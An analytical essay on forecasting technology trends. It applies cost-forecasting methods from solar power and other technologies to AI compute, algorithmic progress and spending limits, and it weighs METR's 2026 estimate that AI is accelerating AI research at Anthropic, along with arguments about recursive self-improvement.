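With independent shocks, ten times as much data reduces the variance from 6K² to 3.3K², so the standard deviation falls by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining variance comes from future shocks, which more data can't remove. A long record helps much more with a distant forecast. Ten years ahead, the variance would be 43K² with three changes and 13K² with thirty.

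The ranges also assume that we know K. If we had estimated the 0.3 from the same three yearly changes, we would have to allow for the chance that those years were unusually calm, and the first range in the table would widen from 0.8–9.1 to about 0.3–23. It is therefore better to estimate K from similar technologies, even though deciding which ones are similar is partly a matter of judgement.

Forecasts of AI's faster trends are much less certain. If the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests kept falling 13-fold a year, it would fall about 2,200-fold in three more years. Even if this price were no more erratic than the cost of DNA sequencing, the 90 percent range would run from 78-fold to 62,000-fold. The true range is probably wider, since AI's price has fallen three times as fast as the cost of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data.

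### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is the possibility of a lasting change in the trend. It allows for uncertainty about the average rate of progress but assumes that the rate is fixed. The trends for some of the 53 technologies did change, and the forecast errors for those technologies are part of the evidence that the method works. But that evidence is about technologies in general, so we can't use it to judge whether AI chips are about to run out of easy improvements.

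Farmer and Lafond also tested only technologies whose costs had fallen reliably over the whole record. They began with 66 and removed 13 that didn't qualify, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster working partway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to remove. People who write about AI make a similar selection when they choose a series because it has been growing fast, and part of any exceptional run is usually luck. For both reasons, the lower ends of the ranges above are probably too high.

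The test also covered only unit costs, whereas training compute is a total that depends on budgets a handful of companies can quickly cut or double. The formula will still produce a range for training compute, but we have no tested set of similar series to take K from. It is safer to forecast spending and price-performance separately and then combine them.

Finally, the formula assumes that the unit stays the same. A kilowatt-hour hardly changes, but Farmer and Lafond's data also included television sets, which got much better as they got cheaper, so their prices alone understate progress. Farmer and Lafond treat such problems as noise that better data would reduce. For AI, prices can also overstate progress, because training to the test can make a given score cheaper to reach without making useful work cheaper.

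### How official forecasts missed the fall in solar costs

The models that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combine the economy, energy and climate, and they rely on assumptions about the future cost of solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, and none was close to the actual rate.

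| | Fall per year | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Highest projection | under 6% | under 46% |
| Long-run trend for solar panels | about 10% | about 65% |
| Actual fall | 15% | 80% |

The actual fall lay outside the whole range of these projections, so they failed even if modellers meant them only as a set of possibilities that would follow from certain assumptions, and not as forecasts. The International Energy Agency's projections of the cost of solar electricity were also consistently too high, even the most optimistic ones.

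Many of the modelling teams' models used Wright's law to account for past progress, but the teams also added limits. Some models had a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and some capped how fast countries could install it. Without limits, solar power takes over implausibly fast in a model that chooses the cheapest energy supply, because falling costs lead to more installation, which lowers costs further. But nobody had good evidence of where the limits should be, and all of them pushed the forecast towards slower progress. Actual costs have since repeatedly fallen below the assumed floors.

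The long-run trend would have done much better, though it would still have predicted a much smaller fall than actually happened. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 10 percent rate is for panels rather than whole systems and comes partly from data after 2010. Way and colleagues mention a fairer example, a forecast published in 2010 that used plain Wright's law and came far closer to the 2020 cost than the official projections.

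Their own alternative is a version of Wright's law with random shocks:

change in log cost = −w × change in log cumulative production + shock

As in Farmer and Lafond's model, part of each shock carries over to the next year, in this case 19 percent. Because the method doesn't predict how much solar power the world will install, Way and colleagues wrote three scenarios for how fast the world moves away from fossil fuels and calculated a range of costs for each. In the fastest scenario, solar electricity costs between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with 95 percent confidence. This range is very wide, but it is still informative because even its upper end is cheap. Way and colleagues put the chance that the fast transition costs less than staying with fossil fuels at about 80 percent.

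Farmer and Lafond also applied their formula to solar panels. Using 33 yearly price changes and a K of 0.15, they calculated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With the same inputs, the formula gives a median price of 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, and a 90 percent range from about 3 cents to 82 cents.

Experts sometimes overestimate technology too. For decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting any cheaper. In both cases, the technology's own record would have been a better guide than people's expectations or hopes.

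### The biological anchors forecast

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) argued that researchers should model AI progress quantitatively, as others already did for energy and other technologies. He cited reviews of old forecasts in which quantitative predictions had generally done better than qualitative ones, and short-term predictions better than long-term ones.

The most influential forecast came in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes her method as simple division. Cotra estimated how much computation training AGI would take and how fast the available computation was growing. Her growth estimate was for effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms.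 She based the training requirement on several "biological anchors", including the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Her median estimate was the early 2050s.

Alexander compares Cotra's growth rates, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with a later review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew about three times as much each year as Cotra and Davidson had expected. The figure below for expected growth in physical compute comes from dividing the other two (3.6/1.3).

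| Growth per year | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in log points. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecasts had left out. Growing by twelve powers of ten, the scale Alexander has in mind, would take 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The full models are more complicated, but the newer growth rates have a similar effect on them, moving the date in Davidson's version from 2043 to 2030.

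Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's but not on a system that doesn't exist yet.

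This adjustment caused a fairly small part of the error. Using the study's rate unchanged would have raised the estimated growth of effective compute only from 3.6-fold to 4.7-fold a year. The bigger problem was that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. AI prices follow the same pattern, falling fastest for scores that models have only recently reached.

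Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model should have used ranges that could change over time, rather than single fixed values, for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The fixed values made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. The same criticism applies to many other forecasts.

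An error range would have made much earlier dates look plausible, even if it was based on the wrong kind of task. Algorithms improved by an average of 0.52 log points a year over the seven years of data, and Farmer and Lafond's relationship gives a K of 0.42. After correcting for correlated shocks, we estimate a 90 percent range of 1.0- to 2.8-fold a year for algorithmic progress over the following five years. The later estimate of 3.0-fold is just outside that range.

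Some critics think the anchors themselves are a bigger problem than the growth rates. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms that seem to have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. It argues that if a method can produce an estimate like that, its other estimates are suspect too, and averaging them only hides the problem. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. His answer doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

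Lin argues in *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin (Linkpost)* that evolution's total computation is an upper limit only if researchers know of a set of possible designs that they can search efficiently and that includes one capable of AGI. Lin also questions whether the model designs of 2022 could reach AGI by getting bigger.

Critics also disagree about whether AI has kept to the path Cotra assumed. The LessWrong reply argues that progress sped up because developers found that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. By its estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this change is too small to upset a forecast that spans twelve powers of ten. One reader of the reply agrees with him, because long answers soon cost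 more than hiring a person.

Nobody can yet tell how accurate the predicted date is. Forecasters can check the growth rates every year and correct them, as Crox did, but they can't do the same for the amount of computation AGI requires. The revised date of 2030 is therefore based on much better growth data but the same guesses about that requirement.

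## Judging whether a trend will slow down or speed up

A record of steady growth doesn't show how long the growth will last. A forecaster also needs to know which resources the growth uses up and whether its results help produce more growth. At recent growth rates, the largest technology companies' capital spending would reach 5 percent of world output in three or four years, so growth in AI computing will probably have to slow around then. There is also fairly good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, but not that this speedup can sustain itself.

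### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, whose growth rate falls as it approaches the ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − size / ceiling)

The table compares two logistic curves with an exponential. All three start at 1 and double in about a year at first.

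| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 970 |

The two logistic curves differ by only 6 percent after three years, which is less than the error in most estimates of AI computing, but they differ almost tenfold after 15 years.

The early data help little because, under the formula, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its initial rate. For the price-performance of AI chips, that would mean a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 log points a year, which is still within Epoch AI's 90 percent range of 0.31 to 0.51. AI chips could therefore be within a factor of ten of their limit without the data showing it.

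A technology can keep improving after the S-curve for one design levels off. DNA sequencing costs fell much faster after 2007 because laboratories changed to a different kind of machine. Evidence of a ceiling for the whole technology has to come from outside the curve, such as from physics, budgets or the supply of inputs.

### Aircraft speed and nuclear power

Airliners got much faster until about 1960. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at roughly 190 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at roughly 570. Today's airliners fly at about the same speed as the 707. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, they would now fly at about 17,000 miles an hour, nearly fast enough to orbit the Earth.

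Faster airliners were physically possible but expensive. Near the speed of sound, air piles up into shock waves and drag rises steeply, so a supersonic plane burns far more fuel per passenger. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few passengers would pay its fares, and sonic booms kept it to routes over water. Airlines bought planes that used less fuel instead. A trend can therefore stop well short of its physical limit, when buyers no longer think the next improvement is worth its price.

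The trend in nuclear power costs reversed in the United States. American reactors completed in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those completed around 1970, even though the industry had far more experience. Regulators added safety requirements while reactors were under construction, particularly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work. Construction took longer, which also raised interest costs. Most American plants had their own design, so it was hard for builders to reuse what they had learned. South Korea built a series of similar reactors and its costs fell, so rising costs aren't inherent to the technology.

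Wright's law would have missed this reversal because it assumes that the product stays the same while experience accumulates. Society wanted safer reactors, which cost more. Something similar could happen to AI if governments or customers require much more testing and security.

### How often trends jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 historical trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record length for a bridge had been growing by 10 metres a year, a new bridge 500 metres beyond the trend would be a 50-year jump.

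The study found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives. The study also found more than 50 jumps that were smaller or less certain.

We can't use these numbers to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after asking people for examples of sudden progress. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 technologies have had a very large jump. If people suggest half of those 20 but only 3 percent of the rest, the study will cover 39 technologies, and ten of them (26 percent) will have had a jump, compared with 2 percent of all 1,000. The study is good evidence that very large jumps happen, but it gives us little reason to expect one in any particular trend.

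### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending is the easiest limit to check, because nothing can outgrow the economy forever. With growth rates in log points:

years left = ln(limit / current spending) / (growth of spending − growth of the economy)

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were recently spending about $920 billion a year on property and equipment, or about 0.8 percent of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. The table assumes that world output grows 5 percent a year in dollar terms.

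| Share of world output | Years left if spending grows 1.7-fold a year | Years left if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The slower rate is close to the longer-run trend. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, or grown about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year. The faster rate matches growth over the past year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but even if only half were for AI, reaching each share would take only about a year and a half longer at the slower rate.

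The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, from 25 to 100 percent in two years. Josh You similarly expects, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, that scaling beyond this stage would require an economic transformation.

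Epoch AI has also found that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. A company could therefore make its next run larger by doing fewer experiments and using that computing for training, but it can only move that computing once.

This spending also depends on revenue. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. With growth like that, companies could afford much larger budgets, but revenue faces the same limit as spending and would reach it sooner.

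### Electricity, chips and data

In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the power capacity of the world's AI data centres to New York State's peak demand, roughly 30 gigawatts. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, AI would need about 500 gigawatts within five years, as much as the whole United States uses on average.

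That would be very hard to supply, but power may not be the main limit before then. In another analysis, Epoch argues that people overrate power as a bottleneck in America. This is plausible partly because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so developers can pay far more for it than most other customers. Epoch also estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less.

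Longer construction times can slow growth even when money is available. A developer that plans for fivefold growth a year and orders a data centre two years ahead has to commit to 25 times its current computing power before it knows how well its next model will sell. The risk was much smaller when it could rent spare machines at a few months' notice. Epoch's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this a heavily underappreciated influence on AI timelines.

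Whether growth in AI chip production slows down depends on how much manufacturing capacity AI companies can still take from other buyers. Based on 2025 figures, they could in principle use eight times as much advanced logic without any new factories. But they already used nearly all the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so using more of either requires new capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Rents for old chips rose during the year, which is consistent with that finding.

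Data is a harder limit to judge. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Under a common rule for splitting compute between larger models and more text, the amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the text must therefore grow 2.2-fold. At that rate, a developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens now would reach 300 trillion in just under three years.

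Developers can get around a shortage of text by reusing what they have, generating more with other models, or training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarcer in law or management. The shortage might therefore slow progress in some fields much more than in others, and an average over many tests could hide the difference.

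### The energy limits of present transistors

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives it as 2.85 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, which is more than 100 million times the limit. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but the limit is still much too far away to help forecast the next decade.

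Supply voltage sets a tighter limit for today's transistors. Markov puts the lowest workable voltage at around 0.2 volts, a fifth of what was then normal. Energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this reduction would cut it by a factor of 25. If energy efficiency kept improving 40 percent a year through lower voltage alone, it would reach this limit in less than ten years.

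AI companies probably couldn't get all of the efficiency gains that Bitcoin miners got from lowering voltage. Low voltage saves energy but slows circuits down. Miners could accept slower chips because the chips were cheap. AI chips cost so much more than the electricity they use that running them slowly would usually waste money.

Markov also gives reasons not to trust such limits too much. A simple optical formula implied that chip makers' lasers could not print features smaller than about 70 nanometres. Engineers used the same lasers for the 22-nanometre generation by distorting the patterns on their masks to compensate for the blur. But the industry has also been too optimistic. Its roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors, counting on solutions that nobody had developed, and the chips of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

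### When a faster trend is only a change of mix

A total can grow at an increasing rate even if none of its parts does. Todd's revenue figures are an example, since OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with $90 of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Its growth would keep speeding up only until the second company made up nearly all of the total.

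*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, explains the recent speedup in AI capabilities in a similar way. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. The post predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

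### Epoch's test for acceleration

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50 percent time horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To avoid rewarding curves that only fitted past data, they fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process.

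Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed it.

WeirdML also gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they are weaker evidence about progress in other kinds of work.

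We can't tell from the test whether progress is still accelerating. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as two straight lines, which would mean that progress sped up once and then held steady. This is the same problem as with S-curves, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the index is rising by 14 points a year. If that pace holds, it will gain 7 points in six months and 42 in three years. If the pace doubles every two years, it will gain 7.6 points in six months and 74 in three years. Six months of data would hardly distinguish the two.

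### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither Moore's Law nor Bitcoin mining is a good precedent for a technology that helps to improve itself, because transistors and hashes don't do research. Chips did help engineers design better chips by running the design software they now depend on, but the industry still needed 18 times as much research effort to keep the same pace. AI could be different if it takes over a large part of the research.

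METR tried to measure this from inside a leading developer, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

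METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

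If the 80 percent figure is right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

The statistical range understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

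Outsiders also can't check the evidence METR found most persuasive, because Anthropic removed the majority of it from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

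METR's access still makes the report more informative than test scores alone, because part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold speedup when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9. In a separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

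### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who made a 2020 forecast using biological anchors, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves.

Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times as fast.

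Finding better algorithms also takes computing for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same amount of computing, tripling algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

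The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's method to training compute that grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency that grows threefold. It leaves out her last adjustment and assumes that AI accounts for 80 percent of each speedup.

| METR's estimate of overall speedup | Part due to AI | Speedup of algorithms | Speedup of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
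| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.7 | 23 |

Assuming that labour and experiments matter equally also has a large effect. If labour had an exponent of 0.8, as Douglas and Verstyuk assumed for AI research output, the labour speedup in the third row would be 3.6 instead of 7.7.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Software developers in its 2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how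 it framed its questions.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate with AI as a plausible cause. That seems reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but doubtful if the speedup is 1.4 times. She also claims that the speedup could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

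### Can the speedup sustain itself?

People call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from AI helping researchers to AI replacing them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more precisely whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing.

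Their answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly improvement in algorithms rises when algorithms are 1 percent better. Two effects determine it. Better algorithms leave fewer easy ideas to find, which slows further progress, but they also make AI more capable and so more useful in research.

| Elasticity | Growth rate after algorithms become twice as efficient |
|---|---|
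| 0.5 | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times as high |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived. If the index rises 14 points a year, that means research productivity grows 3.3-fold a year, less than the 7.1-fold needed to reach the threshold. They also think the effect has been getting stronger, and don't rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

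Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimating that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.6 times (ln 1.15 / ln 1.09). Both estimates are older than METR's report and rest on limited data.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments: that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing, and that progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's findings weaken the last argument but hardly affect the others. Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had sped up but each unit cost more than the one before. Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from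 nearly useless to superhuman very quickly.

METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR. Anthropic's training compute kept growing during the assessment, though no faster than before. AI can double the speed of research while compute is growing, and progress could still fade if compute stopped growing.

The staff polls suggest a way to test which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. If research productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the feedback is above 15 percent per point only if the newer model scored less than five points higher (ln 2 / ln 1.15 = 5.0). The test would require both models' scores and a much better measure of productivity than a poll.

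Experiments could also limit the speedup. If a third of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, the project can become at most three times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

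Compounding over a year seems possible but not the most likely outcome, because the feedback would have to strengthen while experiments, chips and data all keep up. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish to narrow the disagreement. The most useful figures would be how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
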